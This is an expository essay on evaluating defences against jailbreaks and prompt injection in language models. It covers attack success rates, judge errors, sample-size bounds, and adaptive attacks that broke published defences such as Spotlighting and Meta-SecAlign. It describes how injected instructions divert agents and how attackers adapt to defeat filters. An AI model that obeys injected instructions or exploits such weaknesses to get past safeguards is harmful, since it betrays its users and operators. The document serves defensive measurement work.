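# Whether tests of AI defences support safety claims about kinds of model not yet tested

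## What it means to call a defence safe for any model

A large language model produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Developers train the models they release to refuse some requests. A jailbreak is user input that gets a model to produce what its developer forbids. In a prompt injection, the attacker is usually a third party who hides instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page, an email or a job applicant's CV, to divert the model from what its user asked. Injection matters most for agents, models that can call tools to send messages, change files or run code. In *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) list leaked private data and executed malware among the results of successful injections against commercial products.

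A defence is any measure that aims to stop attackers from using a model, or the system around it, to cause harm. Researchers test a new defence on a limited set of models, then often call it "model-agnostic" or offer it for "any LLM". Those words can mean that an engineer could install the defence on any model, or that installing it would make any model safe. Wang and colleagues define "model-agnostic" in the narrower sense, that developers can build and deploy the defence without knowing which model it will protect. A defence can meet that definition and still fail to protect some of the models it is installed on.

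### Counting successful attacks

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that a judge counts as successes, for a stated attacker and budget. The judge may be a person, a list of rules or another model. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that the rate depends on the model, the way of eliciting harm, the scoring rule, the assumed attacker and the sampling method, so changing any of the last four changes the rate even when the model stays the same.

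The number of attempts allowed can, by itself, greatly change an attack success rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, work through a case in which one team allowed 392 sampled answers per harmful request and counted a success if any of them was harmful. Counted that way, a request that works 1% of the time on a single try works about 98% of the time. They therefore treat an attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, which is defined only once someone has specified what counts as success, which harmful goals are included and what conditions the attacker works under.

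### Where the model enters each kind of defence

The simplest defence is a protective prompt, a passage that the operator adds to the model's input to remind it of its rules. Anyone can copy the passage unchanged to another model, but its effect depends entirely on how that model responds. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of jailbreak attacks and defences, concludes that such prompts rely heavily on the model's existing safety training. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026), a paper on agents that call tools, reports a prompt-level protocol that cut unwanted actions from 100% to 1% on GPT-4.1-mini and to zero on three other models, but it still concludes that each model needs its own validation.

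Safety training changes a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its answers. The training data, objective and settings can be reused as a recipe, but someone has to run the training again on every new model. Xu and colleagues therefore mark all seven training-based defences in their comparison as specific to a model. Results can also depend heavily on the details of the recipe. Meta-SecAlign was trained on simulated injections with an objective that keeps the trained model close to the undefended one, which *SecPO* (2026) identifies as one source of its weakness. *SecPO* replaces this with an objective that pulls the model towards the predicted answers of an ideal model. Across three strong attacks, the highest attack success rate was 13.3% for the new model and 94.0% for Meta-SecAlign. The claim that "training against injections works" would cover both models despite this difference.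 A claim that safety training will protect an untested model is therefore a prediction about what one particular recipe will produce when run on that model.

A separate filter sits outside the model and may block a suspicious input, remove the suspicious part, or check the answer before the user sees it. In *SoK*, a survey of such filters, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) define a successful jailbreak as one where the filter lets the exchange through and the model produces something harmful. Suppose a filter that blocks inputs lets through 5% of a static attack set, meaning a fixed list of attacks that nobody adjusts to the defence or the model. Then at most 5% of the attacks on that list can succeed against any model behind the filter, however weak, and fewer will succeed if the model resists some of those that get through.

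DataFilter, which strips injected instructions out of the data before the model reads it, shows roughly this pattern. Wang, Chen and colleagues tested it on one type of attack in a standard test set, where it cut the attack success rate from 11.5% to 1.8% for GPT-4o and from 95.0% to 4.6% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. However, the ceiling applies only to the listed attacks. An attacker who writes new inputs for a particular filter and model may exceed it, and a filter that checks answers has to handle whatever sort of answers a new model gives.

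System-design defences limit what the whole system can do. Wang, Chen and colleagues tested a light version as an alternative to their own filter. In it, an agent picks the tools it needs before it reads any untrusted material, so an agent asked to summarise emails has no tools for anything else. For the two strongest attack styles in that test, the success rate against GPT-4o fell from about 42% to between 6% and 7%. The model still chooses its own tools, so the defence depends partly on its judgement. Stricter designs place that decision outside the model and aim for security by design, but they require more engineering and handle a narrower range of tasks.

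For claims about new models, the four kinds of defence fall into two groups, fixed components and recipes. A protective prompt, a finished filter and a rule about tools are fixed components, because each is used unchanged with every new model. Safety training is a recipe. A recipe can also produce a fixed component, as with DataFilter, a small Llama model that was trained once and then frozen for use with other models.

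### The verdict written out

A model-independent verdict is the claim that a defence meets a stated safety standard whatever model it protects. Write D(m) for model m with defence D in place, ASR for the attack success rate, and U for the defended system's score on ordinary, harmless work. The verdict then reads:

For every model m in the set M, and every attacker a within budget B: ASR(D(m), a) ≤ e, and U(D(m)) ≥ u.

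Here e is the highest attack success rate the standard tolerates, and u is the lowest acceptable usefulness. Most published claims leave at least one of these letters unspecified, and claims about "any model" don't specify M.

An average across models can't show that a defence is safe for every model. If nine of ten models never yield to an attack and the tenth yields 90% of the time, the average is 9%. That would pass a 10% threshold, even though the defence fails on the tenth model.

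The budget B covers the attacker's number of attempts, computing power and knowledge. Across several collections of ready-made attacks, an average of about 2% succeeded against DataFilter. Under an adaptive attack, which an attacker adjusts to the particular defence and model, the success rate on one of the same benchmarks was 83%, compared with 100% with no defence. Wang, Chen and colleagues call the knowledge they gave this attacker unrealistic but useful as a worst case, and they acknowledge that their filter does not stop the strongest adaptive attacks. With e at 10%, DataFilter passes if B allows only ready-made attacks but fails if B also allows adaptive ones, so the right verdict depends on which attackers the operator has to guard against.

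The floor u is needed because a system that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. Wang, Chen and colleagues encountered a mild form of this problem in development, when an early filter that could not read the user's request reached 0% attack success on one benchmark by deleting every sentence that looked like an instruction, including many harmless ones. Another detector in their comparison cut GPT-4o's success at ordinary tasks from 81.4% to 36.6% because it kept flagging harmless material. A model's refusal of harmless requests is commonly called over-refusal. The loss of usefulness depends on the protected model as well as the defence. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) finds that LlamaGuard, a widely used filter, preserved mathematics scores reasonably well for some models but sharply reduced accuracy on law questions. Measuring U on one model and one kind of task is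 therefore weak evidence that U meets the floor on another model or task.

When the defence is a training recipe, D(m) is a newly trained model, and two teams that run the same recipe on the same m may get different models. Anyone who calls a recipe safe for any model must therefore also mean every competent run of it, or say whose run they mean.

### Five claims of rising strength

People who say that a defence works may be making any of five claims, and each requires a premise that the weaker ones don't.

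1. The defence meets the standard on one configuration: this version of this model, these settings, this class of attackers. That needs a sound measurement. Chouldechova and colleagues separate the descriptive statement that so many attacks succeeded in a test from the inference that attacks of that kind succeed at a certain rate, and from the evaluative step of calling the system safe. Even this smallest claim carries a date when the provider can change the model behind a name. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* describes an attack that beat a protective prompt on GPT-4.1-mini in 120 out of 120 held-out tasks and no longer worked in later test periods, for reasons its experiments could not identify.

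2. The defence meets the standard on every model tested. The added premise is that each single verdict is sound under the same attackers and the same judge. Small doubts accumulate: if each of twenty verdicts independently has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all twenty are right is about 36%.

3. The defence will meet the standard on a new model of a tested kind, for instance the next release in a model family whose earlier members passed. Now the tested models have to represent the kind, and results within the kind have to vary by less than the margin between the observed rates and e. Both are statistical premises, and more data of the right sort can support them.

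4. The defence will meet the standard on an untested class of model. Here more results from the old classes do not help much by themselves. The claim needs a reason to think that whatever makes the defence work on the tested models is also present in the new class, and that is a premise about mechanism.

5. The defence meets the standard on all models, including those that nobody has yet built. A single counterexample refutes this, and no finite set of tests can establish it. Its support has to come from an argument that does not mention the model's behaviour at all, for example that the surrounding system cannot carry out the harmful action whatever text the model produces.

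We have particular reason to doubt that a defence is safe for all models if it works through the model's own reading of its input. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack on databases that engineers can prevent by keeping commands separate from data. A language model has no inherent separation between the two, because it predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. Detectors, training and markings around untrusted data all try to add this separation, but the NCSC thinks it very possible that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be.

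A published result can often be placed on this ladder easily by checking which models were tested. Wang, Chen and colleagues write that their trained filter can be deployed directly to secure any LLM. Their security tests used two protected models, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so the evidence supports the claim only for those models and the attackers tested. Extending it to other models or attackers is extrapolation. Niloy and Rahaman (2026) are more careful in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, a smaller and provisional study. A protective prompt cut attack success from 50% to 10% on one model and from 45% to 5% on another, with twenty attack prompts each, but they decline to call it portable across model families because they tested only two models.

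### Relative and absolute claims

The five claims all concern an absolute standard, a rate at or below e. Many papers instead report how much the defence reduced the rate. Xu and colleagues, for example, define "defense success rate" as the fall in attack success divided by the rate without the defence. A score of 0 means the defence had no effect, and 1 means that every attack that used to succeed now fails.

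A defence can cut attack success by the same proportion on every model and still leave some models short of a safety standard. For example, a hypothetical defence might cut the success rate by exactly 60% on every model. It would lower the rate from 20% to 8% on one model and from 80% to 32% on another. If the standard is 10%, the first model passes and the second fails. A report that the defence cuts successful attacks by 60% on any model would be true, but the second model's operator could not tell from it whether that model meets the standard.

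The argument is missing a premise about the model's undefended rate. A relative cut of r brings a model to the threshold e or below only if its undefended rate is at most e / (1 − r), which is 25% for a 60% cut and a 10% threshold. Across thirteen jailbreak methods, Xu and colleagues measured average success rates of 16.8% for OpenAI's o1-mini and 61.9% for an early Mistral model. The invented defence would reduce these to about 7% and 25%, so only o1-mini would meet the threshold.

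If 8% of attacks succeed against a model with no defence, the model will meet a standard that allows 10% even with a defence that does nothing. Low attack success rates on well-trained models are therefore weak evidence that the defence helped. Someone who wants to use the defence on a weaker model also needs the success rates without it, measured on the same attacks.

### What makes a class new

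A model class is a group of models that share a feature that could change how a defence works, such as their architecture, training method, input types or use as agents. The features that matter differ between defences because defences rely on different things. A model is new to a defence when it differs from the tested models in something the defence relies on.

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) describes two detectors that read a model's attention maps, which record how much weight the model gives each part of its input as it writes. The detectors raise an alarm when that weight falls on untrusted material. For such a detector, a model built without attention is a new class, and so in practice is any commercial model whose provider keeps the internals closed. The change in architecture may matter little to a filter that only reads incoming text. For that filter,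 a model is a new class if it accepts images or can read an encoding that the filter cannot.

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* also covers training methods that teach a model to keep to a fixed format, with instructions in one place and data in another. For these methods, it matters whether a new model's inputs still come in that format. DataFilter works poorly when the user's message is very long, as happens in agents whose developers put tool descriptions and policies into it. A change in how people build agents could therefore mean that the filter's earlier test results no longer apply, even to a familiar model. A hard restriction on tools does not depend on the model's architecture or training, but it becomes untested again as soon as the system gains a tool that the restriction does not mention.

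Names and version numbers are therefore a poor guide to whether a model belongs to a class on which a defence has already been tested. For a given defence, a tested model may belong to the same class as a rival developer's model but a different class from its own successor. Telling which models belong together requires an account of how the defence works. Without one, it is prudent to treat any sizeable change in a model as creating a new class.

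Newness in this sense means that evidence is missing, and a defence may well still work in the untested case. The model in *SecPO* also resisted adaptive injections hidden in images, although its makers had not set that as a goal and learned of it only after running the attacks.

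## What one test of one defended model can show

Published evidence about defences often comes as an evaluation matrix, a table of models against defences, sometimes repeated for several attacks. Each cell gives the result for one model with one defence under one attack. Claims about untested models rest on these cells, so an error in producing a cell's result carries over into the claim. Suppose a team sends the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a widely used test list, to a defended model and records no successful attacks. The team enters 0% in the cell, and an operator has to decide how reassuring that result is.

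### What the rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues treat the number in a cell as an estimate of an underlying probability, like the survival rate in a drug trial. The 520 requests matter as a sample of the harmful requests people might make, just as patients in a trial matter to doctors mainly because they represent future patients. The underlying probability depends on the success criteria, the distribution of goals and the attack conditions, including whether attackers prepare their attacks on the target model or on another one.

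The team can't observe this probability directly, so it uses a list of requests in place of the distribution of goals and a judge's verdicts in place of the success criteria. Either can be a poor substitute. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly harmful requests about political activities from a large published evaluation. Only one clearly broke the OpenAI policy behind that category, seven were borderline, and two clearly did not break it. A model could answer most of these requests, and so have a high attack success rate, without doing anything its developer forbids.

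Settings that papers often don't report also affect results. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) ran one attack on one undefended model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, under several configurations that a competent researcher might choose. They varied the conversation format, the model's numerical precision and the characters the attack could use. The attack's success rate ranged from 71% to 85%, and fell to 47% when they left out the system message. A test result therefore describes a model in a particular configuration, and an operator who applies it to the same model in a different configuration is already extrapolating.

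### When two rates can be compared

Checking whether a defence works as well on model B as on model A means comparing two cells. Chouldechova and colleagues set two requirements for such a comparison. Conceptual coherence means that the two underlying probabilities are of the same kind, so that comparing them would make sense even if we knew both exactly. Measurement validity means that the observed rates are sound measurements of those probabilities. A medical study that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one would lack conceptual coherence, and recruiting more patients would not fix that.

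Differences in the number of attempts produce this fault. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. Suppose that 2% of attempts succeed against each of two defended models. A team that allows one attempt per request will report a success rate of about 2% for the first model, and a team that allows fifty will report about 64% for the second, even though the models are equally safe.

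The number of attempts can greatly change the result of a real test. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 plainly worded harmful requests to Llama 2. With one answer per request, none of three judges counted any successes. With 100 answers per request, one judge counted success on half the requests and another on all of them. Changing the number of attempts can also reverse the ranking of two attacks. On another model, one of their attacks had a success rate 32 percentage points higher than a rival's under the original settings, but 50 points lower when both were limited to five answers per request. The change also altered how the first attack searched, so Nguyen and colleagues do not attribute the reversal to the number of attempts alone.

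The attacker can also change unintentionally from one model's test to the next. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026), a study led by a company that sells AI security testing, used an automated attacker to try to extract secrets from three models with no added defence. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 leaked everything within 10 rounds of attack, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached its worst leak only after 300. Deep and colleagues attribute the difference to Claude's built-in resistance. But the study also used each model to run the attack on itself, so Claude may have lasted longer because it was the weaker attacker.

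### Errors by the judge

Even with identical attempts and attackers, the judge can make equally safe models look different. Let α be the true probability of success, TPR the share of harmful answers that the judge correctly flags, and FPR the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. The rate that the team should expect to observe is

expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks on two systems each produce harmful answers half the time, and a judge scores each system's answers with 80% accuracy. The expected measured attack success rates (ASR) are nevertheless 46% and 60%, because the judge makes different kinds of errors on the two systems. On the first, it correctly flags 76% of harmful answers (the true positive rate, TPR) and wrongly flags 16% of harmless ones (the false positive rate, FPR). On the second, these rates are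 90% and 30%. Equal judge accuracy therefore doesn't ensure a fair comparison. Evaluators can recover a system's true attack success probability as (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR), but they have to measure TPR and FPR on that system's own answers.

Judges can disagree far more than this. Across three models, Nguyen and colleagues found that a translation-based attack succeeded on 96.0% of requests according to a judge that checks only for the absence of stock refusal phrases. The rate was 62.7% according to a trained classifier and 2.7% according to a language model that scored the content of the answers. They read the 50 selected answers from one of the models and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. For another attack, the classifier's rate was lower than the language model's, at 0% compared with 37.3%. Without human labels for each answer, Nguyen and colleagues could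 not calculate how often each judge was wrong. Judges may also disagree partly because they define success differently. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) notes that the six widely used judges it compares were built around different definitions of a jailbreak.

A judge's errors may depend on which model produced the answers, which is a worry for claims about new models. Beyer and colleagues compared two popular judges on more than five million answers and found that their verdicts differed by up to 24 percentage points across models, even though the models all descended from the same Mistral model. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked four judges, including one of those two, against more than 6,000 human labels, on answers from four models under five attacks. On average the judges did only slightly better than chance. The human labellers saw only answers that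 an automatic judge had flagged, so the sample leaves out most of the plain refusals, which are easy to judge. But flagged answers are the ones counted in an attack success rate, and a defence that changes how a model phrases its answers may change how often the judge is wrong about them.

Repeated attempts make a false alarm more likely. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, it will record a successful attack about 63% of the time over 100 independent answers to one request, even if every answer is harmless. Beyer and colleagues suggest that anyone proposing a new attack or defence should have a person check about 100 answers, which adds little to the cost of an evaluation.

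### What zero successes establish

Return to the cell that reads 0%, and assume for now that the judge is perfect and the 520 attempts are independent. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of seeing no successes in n attempts is (1 − p)^n. A high p would make a clean result unlikely. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with the result, set this chance equal to 5% and solve:

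(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For n = 520 this gives 0.57%, so the team can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is no higher than about 1 in 174. A million attempts of the same kind could still produce up to about 5,700 successes without contradicting the test. The bound rises if the judge misses harmful answers. A judge that catches only half of them doubles it to about 1.1%. The same formula applies to a sample of models, where n is usually far smaller.

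Kaur, in a single-author preprint from a security company's laboratory, asks a related question: how far should a clean result change someone's mind? The method is to compare two hypotheses, that the harm rate is p and that it is half of p. A clean result multiplies the odds on the worse hypothesis by

[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n.

At a harm rate of 1%, halving those odds takes 138 clean prompts and cutting them tenfold takes 458. Kaur also considers a simpler standard, that a model with a 1% harm rate should have less than a 5% chance of passing without a single failure. Meeting that standard takes 299 prompts. AdvBench's 520 prompts are enough for all three.

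A test of 520 prompts is far from enough for rarer harms. If the two possible harm rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, a clean run multiplies the odds of the higher rate by only 0.77, and a model with that rate would produce a clean run 59% of the time. Kaur uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the most that any single result can shift belief within a given testing budget. With a budget of 100,000 prompts, even a perfect score can't halve the odds of the higher rate if that rate is below roughly 1 in 72,000 and the lower rate is half of it. A list of prompts cannot support a claim that a defence prevents a rare catastrophe, so that claim needs another kind of evidence.

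This arithmetic covers only one of Kaur's three conditions for drawing conclusions from a test, that there is enough data. The test inputs must also represent what the system will meet in use, and the model's success must reflect a resistance that extends beyond the particular wordings tested. Adding more prompts of the same sort doesn't help meet either of these conditions. Kaur compared AdvBench and another common list, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries and found the test prompts more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. The real queries came from ordinary use, though, and the prompts of actual attackers may look more like the lists, which weakens the evidence that the lists are unrepresentative. Even so, a clean result on one distribution of inputs puts no limit on the harm rate under another without a justified assumption linking the two.

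The calculations also assume independent attempts, but test writers often produce many prompts from a few templates. A model that refuses one prompt will probably refuse others from the same template, so each extra variant adds less information than an independent prompt would. A standard approximation adjusts for this by dividing the number of prompts, n, by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between results that share a template. With ten prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the 520 prompts provide about as much information as 274 independent ones.

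Attempts are not at all independent when an attacker learns from each one. Kaur counts a hundred probes by an expert, each informed by the last, as one trial, so using n = 100 in the formula would be a mistake. The strength of the evidence from a failed campaign depends on how well such campaigns distinguish weak systems from strong ones. If a campaign would break 90% of weak systems and 10% of strong ones, a single failure divides the odds that the system is weak by nine. If it would instead break 85% of strong ones, a failure cuts those odds by only a third. Testers can estimate the figure for weak systems by running the same campaign on a system they know to be vulnerable. In a test of a defence, the same model without the defence is a natural choice, if it is vulnerable.

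### Attackers who adapt to the defence

The strongest evidence on what a determined attacker can do comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences, each with the method they thought most likely to work. For most of these defences, the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The defences included protective prompts, safety training, filters, and checks that rely on information hidden from the attacker. The attackers were automated programs that revised their attempts in response to feedback, and people competing for $20,000 in prizes. Nasr and colleagues verified the successful attacks by hand, which removes much of the worry that judges counted failed attacks as successes.

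Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. The agent tests used AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks with injections planted in the material the agent reads. Against Spotlighting, a protective prompt that marks off trusted text, the attack success rate was as low as 1% for AgentDojo's static attacks and above 95% for an automated search. Against Meta-SecAlign, the injection-trained model discussed earlier, it rose from a published 2% to 96%. PIGuard had the lowest attack success rate of the filters, 71%, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%.

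The results for individual models show where Spotlighting's 1% came from.

| Model | No defence, static attacks | No defence, adaptive search | Spotlighting, static attacks | Spotlighting, adaptive search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% | 28% | 99% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 0% | 47% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 35% | 100% | 28% | 99% |
| Meta-SecAlign 70B | 5% | 96% | 1% | 99% |

The 1% rate is for Spotlighting added to Meta-SecAlign, a model already trained to resist injections, which scored 5% without Spotlighting. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting barely changed the static rate. Anyone who saw only the 1% result would credit Spotlighting with resistance that came mostly from the model. The adaptive rate should also be reported with its model, because it was above 95% on three of the four models but 47% on GPT-5 Mini. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger attack budget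 would break GPT-5 Mini too, but they did not test this.

A test's result also depends on what the attacker knows. MELON is a defence that relies on a hidden check. On Llama-3.3 70B, 76% of attacks got past it when the attacker knew nothing about it, and 95% did when the attacker knew its design.

As a group, people did better than the automated search. In the 29 scenarios that both attempted, at least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%, with up to 800 queries per scenario. This comparison favours the people, because up to several hundred of them attempted each scenario and the search had a single run. Of the three people who tried all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search. It is safer to conclude that neither kind of attacker can replace the other.

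The competition also shows why averaging over attackers can mislead. Fewer than 1% of people's submissions succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, with or without Spotlighting, but many of those submissions came from inexperienced entrants. A security team has to worry about the few people who succeeded, because one of them can publish a working attack for others to copy.

### How long the attacker keeps trying

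Deep and colleagues studied the length of an attack directly. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a set of secrets and one of several defences, and had a second copy of the model attack it with ten attempts per round, using the responses to improve the next round. The "sandwich" defence, which puts security rules at both the start and the end of the prompt, had a leak rate of 0.4% after 25 rounds. Over 277 rounds the rate was 3.8%, and the worst leak had gone from a fragment of the instructions to the secrets themselves. (Deep and colleagues define the rate as a share of rounds, but 0.4% of 25 rounds is impossible. Both figures fit a share of individual attempts: 1 of 250 in the short test.)

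The difference is too large to be due to chance in the short test. If the leak rate had been 3.8% all along, 250 independent attempts would have produced nine or ten leaks on average, and the chance of one or none would have been less than one in a thousand. The attacker was getting better, so the early attempts were not representative of the later ones, and no confidence interval calculated from them would have covered the later results.

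The defences that failed did so suddenly. The attacker made little progress for many rounds and then broke through in a single round, so there was no gradual weakening from which a tester might have predicted the failure. The breakthroughs came at rounds 39, 49, 84, 247 and 277, all after a 25-round test would have ended. A fixed rule that blocked any answer containing text from the secret prompt held throughout. Deep and colleagues report only one long campaign for each defence that failed, so chance may partly explain the order in which they failed. The company also has a commercial interest in advising longer tests. However, the basic finding agrees with independent work by Nasr and colleagues.

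### Attacks prepared on other models

Another problem with static attack sets, especially for claims about new models, is that researchers usually assemble them from attacks that worked on earlier models. Testing a new model with such a set measures how well those old attacks carry over. A low success rate may mean that the defence is strong, but it may also mean that the developer trained the model on the published attacks, or that the attacks exploited a behaviour of older models that the new one does not share.

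Static attacks in AgentDojo succeeded 0% of the time against GPT-5 Mini, both with each defence that Nasr and colleagues tried and with no defence. The static results therefore could not be used to tell a good defence from a useless one on this model, though adding them to a table would have recorded another success for each defence. The adaptive search, which developed its attacks on the system under test, succeeded 75% of the time against the undefended model and between 47% and 81% of the time against the defended ones.

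Even attacks optimised afresh for each model can rely on assumptions drawn from older models. Beyer and colleagues point out that many automated attacks steer the model towards fixed wording, chosen because it resembles how some models begin when they comply. A model that naturally uses different wording when it complies is harder to steer this way, so it looks safer than it is. Training can have a similar effect. R2D2, a model trained against one such attack, was fairly resistant to other attacks that aimed for the same wording but remained vulnerable to one that relied on it much less.

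### Static tests as a first screen

Static tests are still useful because their failures are informative even when their passes are not. An attacker who can choose any attack within the budget can choose one from the list, so the success rate on a static set is a floor for what a capable attacker could achieve. Suppose the standard allows a 10% success rate and 15 of 50 listed attacks succeed. A system that met the standard would produce a result that bad less than once in a thousand tests, so the team can reject the defence on that model without hiring anybody to attack it. Spotlighting would have failed such a test on two of the four models in the table, with an attack success rate of 28% on each.

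The screen also takes little compute. Beyer and colleagues calculate that one widely used attack, at its default settings, needs 256,000 passes through the model to prepare a single prompt, whereas a ready-made prompt needs one answer and one judgement. They acknowledge that small tests let researchers with little money try out ideas quickly, and that a few dozen prompts are enough when the effect is large. Fine comparisons need more, since even 75 successes in 150 attempts leave a 95% interval from about 42% to 58%. But a developer can rerun the same list after every change to a model and quickly notice if a prompt that used to be blocked now gets through.

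A pass can also support a modest claim. Kaur argues that lists of a few hundred prompts are adequate for fairly common kinds of harm, and that at a 1% harm rate a clean run of 520 prompts is stronger evidence than a single observed failure. Nasr and colleagues also accept that filters help stop unsophisticated attackers. If an operator is concerned only about people who copy published attacks, a current static test set may come close to measuring the relevant risk. An operator who faces more determined attackers needs to test the particular model and defence with adaptive attacks. Nasr and colleagues recommend that people who propose a defence start by trying to break it by hand.

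## Tables of results across models and defences

Even a thorough test of one defended model can't show whether the same defence would work on another model. An evaluation matrix, which is a table of results across models and defences, can provide evidence about that. Whether the table supports a claim about models outside it depends on how researchers filled it in and on how much each defence's effect varies from model to model.

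### How researchers build a matrix

Ideally, the models would differ in whatever features each defence relies on, but researchers choose models they can access and afford. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) explain unusually plainly why they left out the strongest commercial models: attacks almost never succeeded against those models in pilot runs, providers may tighten the filters on accounts that keep sending forbidden requests, and large tests through a paid service are expensive. Researchers can't measure a defence's effect on a model that already resists nearly every attack, so most of what they learn about defences comes from weaker and often older models.

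Each defended run needs an undefended run on the same model, with the same attacks and the same number of attempts. When Luo and Han sent plainly worded harmful requests to Vicuna, an early open model, 58% of the requests succeeded within 5 attempts and 98% within 80. A useless defence could therefore appear to lower the success rate by 40 points if the defended run allowed 5 attempts and the undefended run allowed 80. If the defence is extra safety training, the undefended run should use the same model before that training.

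Many attacks and defences also use a second model, for example to reword a request. If this helper varied between cells of the table, its effects could be mistaken for differences between defences. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *PANDAGUARD*, therefore used Llama-3.1-8B as the helper throughout, both for writing attacks and for running defences. Their results may not hold for a defence with a stronger helper.

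The same judge must also score every cell. In *TeleAI-Safety* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), 19 automatic evaluators scored one attack on one undefended model, and the success rates ranged from 0% to 95%. Even a shared judge can favour some models. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) checked for this in *INFUSE*, a benchmark of prompt injection against command-line agents. GPT-4o-mini judged all 19 models in their table, including itself, and was 2.4 percentage points more lenient towards its own family. Its agreement with human labels was only 0.53, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and it tended to miss successful attacks. A committee of three models from different developers reached 0.92.

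The last component is a measure of usefulness. Shen and colleagues and Luo and Han both use AlpacaEval, in which a judge compares a model's answers to ordinary requests with those of a reference model. Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs*, look for a kind of damage that such scores can miss. For example, a translation program should translate a sentence that looks like an instruction. If a defence makes the program omit the sentence, an attack success rate counts this as a success for the defence because the attack failed. Hermon and colleagues therefore planted questions in documents so that a model's output would show whether it had answered the question, treated it as part of the document, or skipped it. In one task, the model lists the universities in a text, and a planted question mentions one more. A model that treats the question as part of the document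 adds that university to its list.

### The parts of a cell

Write y(m, d) for the attack success rate of model m with defence d. A standard way to analyse such a table splits each entry into four parts:

y(m, d) = μ + λ(m) + δ(d) + γ(m, d).

Here μ is the overall mean, λ(m) is how far model m's average is above or below μ, and δ(d) is the same for defence d. The interaction, γ(m, d), is the rest of the result, which is specific to this combination of model and defence.

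Count "no defence" as one of the columns and label it 0. The defence's effect on model m is then the difference between two entries in the same row:

y(m, d) − y(m, 0) = [δ(d) − δ(0)] + [γ(m, d) − γ(m, 0)].

The overall mean and the model effect cancel out. The first bracket is the same for every model, so an estimate from the tested models also applies to a new one. The second bracket differs from model to model and cannot be inferred from the first. A result carries over to a new model to the extent that the second bracket is small.

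An invented example with three models and two defences shows how much this can matter.

| Model | No defence | Defence X | Defence Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 12% | 30% |
| B | 40% | 8% | 20% |
| C | 20% | 24% | 10% |
| Average | 40% | 14.7% | 20% |

Suppose a team has tested X only on models A and B and found that it cut successful attacks by 80% on both. The team would predict a 4% success rate for attacks on C, but the actual rate is 24%, which is worse than with no defence. The team would have predicted Y's result correctly, because Y halves the rate on all three models. X has the better average, though, so an operator of model C who chose by the averages would get a rate of 24% instead of the 10% that Y gives.

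In the formula, the mean of the nine entries is 24.9%, C's model effect is −6.9 points and X's defence effect is −10.2 points. Their sum predicts 7.8% for C with X. The actual entry is 16.2 points higher, and that difference is the interaction.

Y also has an interaction when the analyst works in percentage points, since it removes 30 points from A, 20 from B and 10 from C. Percentage points are also a poor scale for prediction here. X removes an average of 40 points from A and B, and subtracting 40 from C's 20% gives an impossible −20%. If the analyst instead fits the model to the logarithms of the rates, Y's effect becomes constant because Y halves every rate. X's interaction remains on any scale that keeps the rates in order, because X lowers the rate on A and raises it on C.

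Real entries also contain measurement error, and with one number per cell an analyst can't separate error from interaction. Suppose each cell in the example came from 100 independent attacks. The 95% interval for X's effect on C would run from about 7 points better to 15 points worse, so the team could not say that X harms C. It could still reject the predicted 4%, because at that rate 24 of 100 attacks would almost never succeed. To show that a 4-point rise was more than chance, the team would need roughly 800 attacks per cell. A team can therefore often show that a defence has failed to carry over with far fewer attacks than it would need to show that the defence does harm.

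### A nearly complete matrix

PandaGuard is a software framework for attacks and defences, with a benchmark built on it. Shen and colleagues implemented 12 defences and tested nine of them, each on all 49 models against 19 attacks. They counted an attack as successful only if the judge gave the model's answer the maximum harmfulness score, which keeps the success rates low.

They write that all the defences reduce attack success. This is true on average, though the weakest defence barely lowers the average, but it is not true for every individual model. The table below shows three of the nine defences. In Paraphrase, a helper model rewords the request before the protected model sees it. Goal Priority is a prompt that tells the model to put safety ahead of helpfulness. SmoothLLM makes small random changes to several copies of the request and goes by the majority of the answers.

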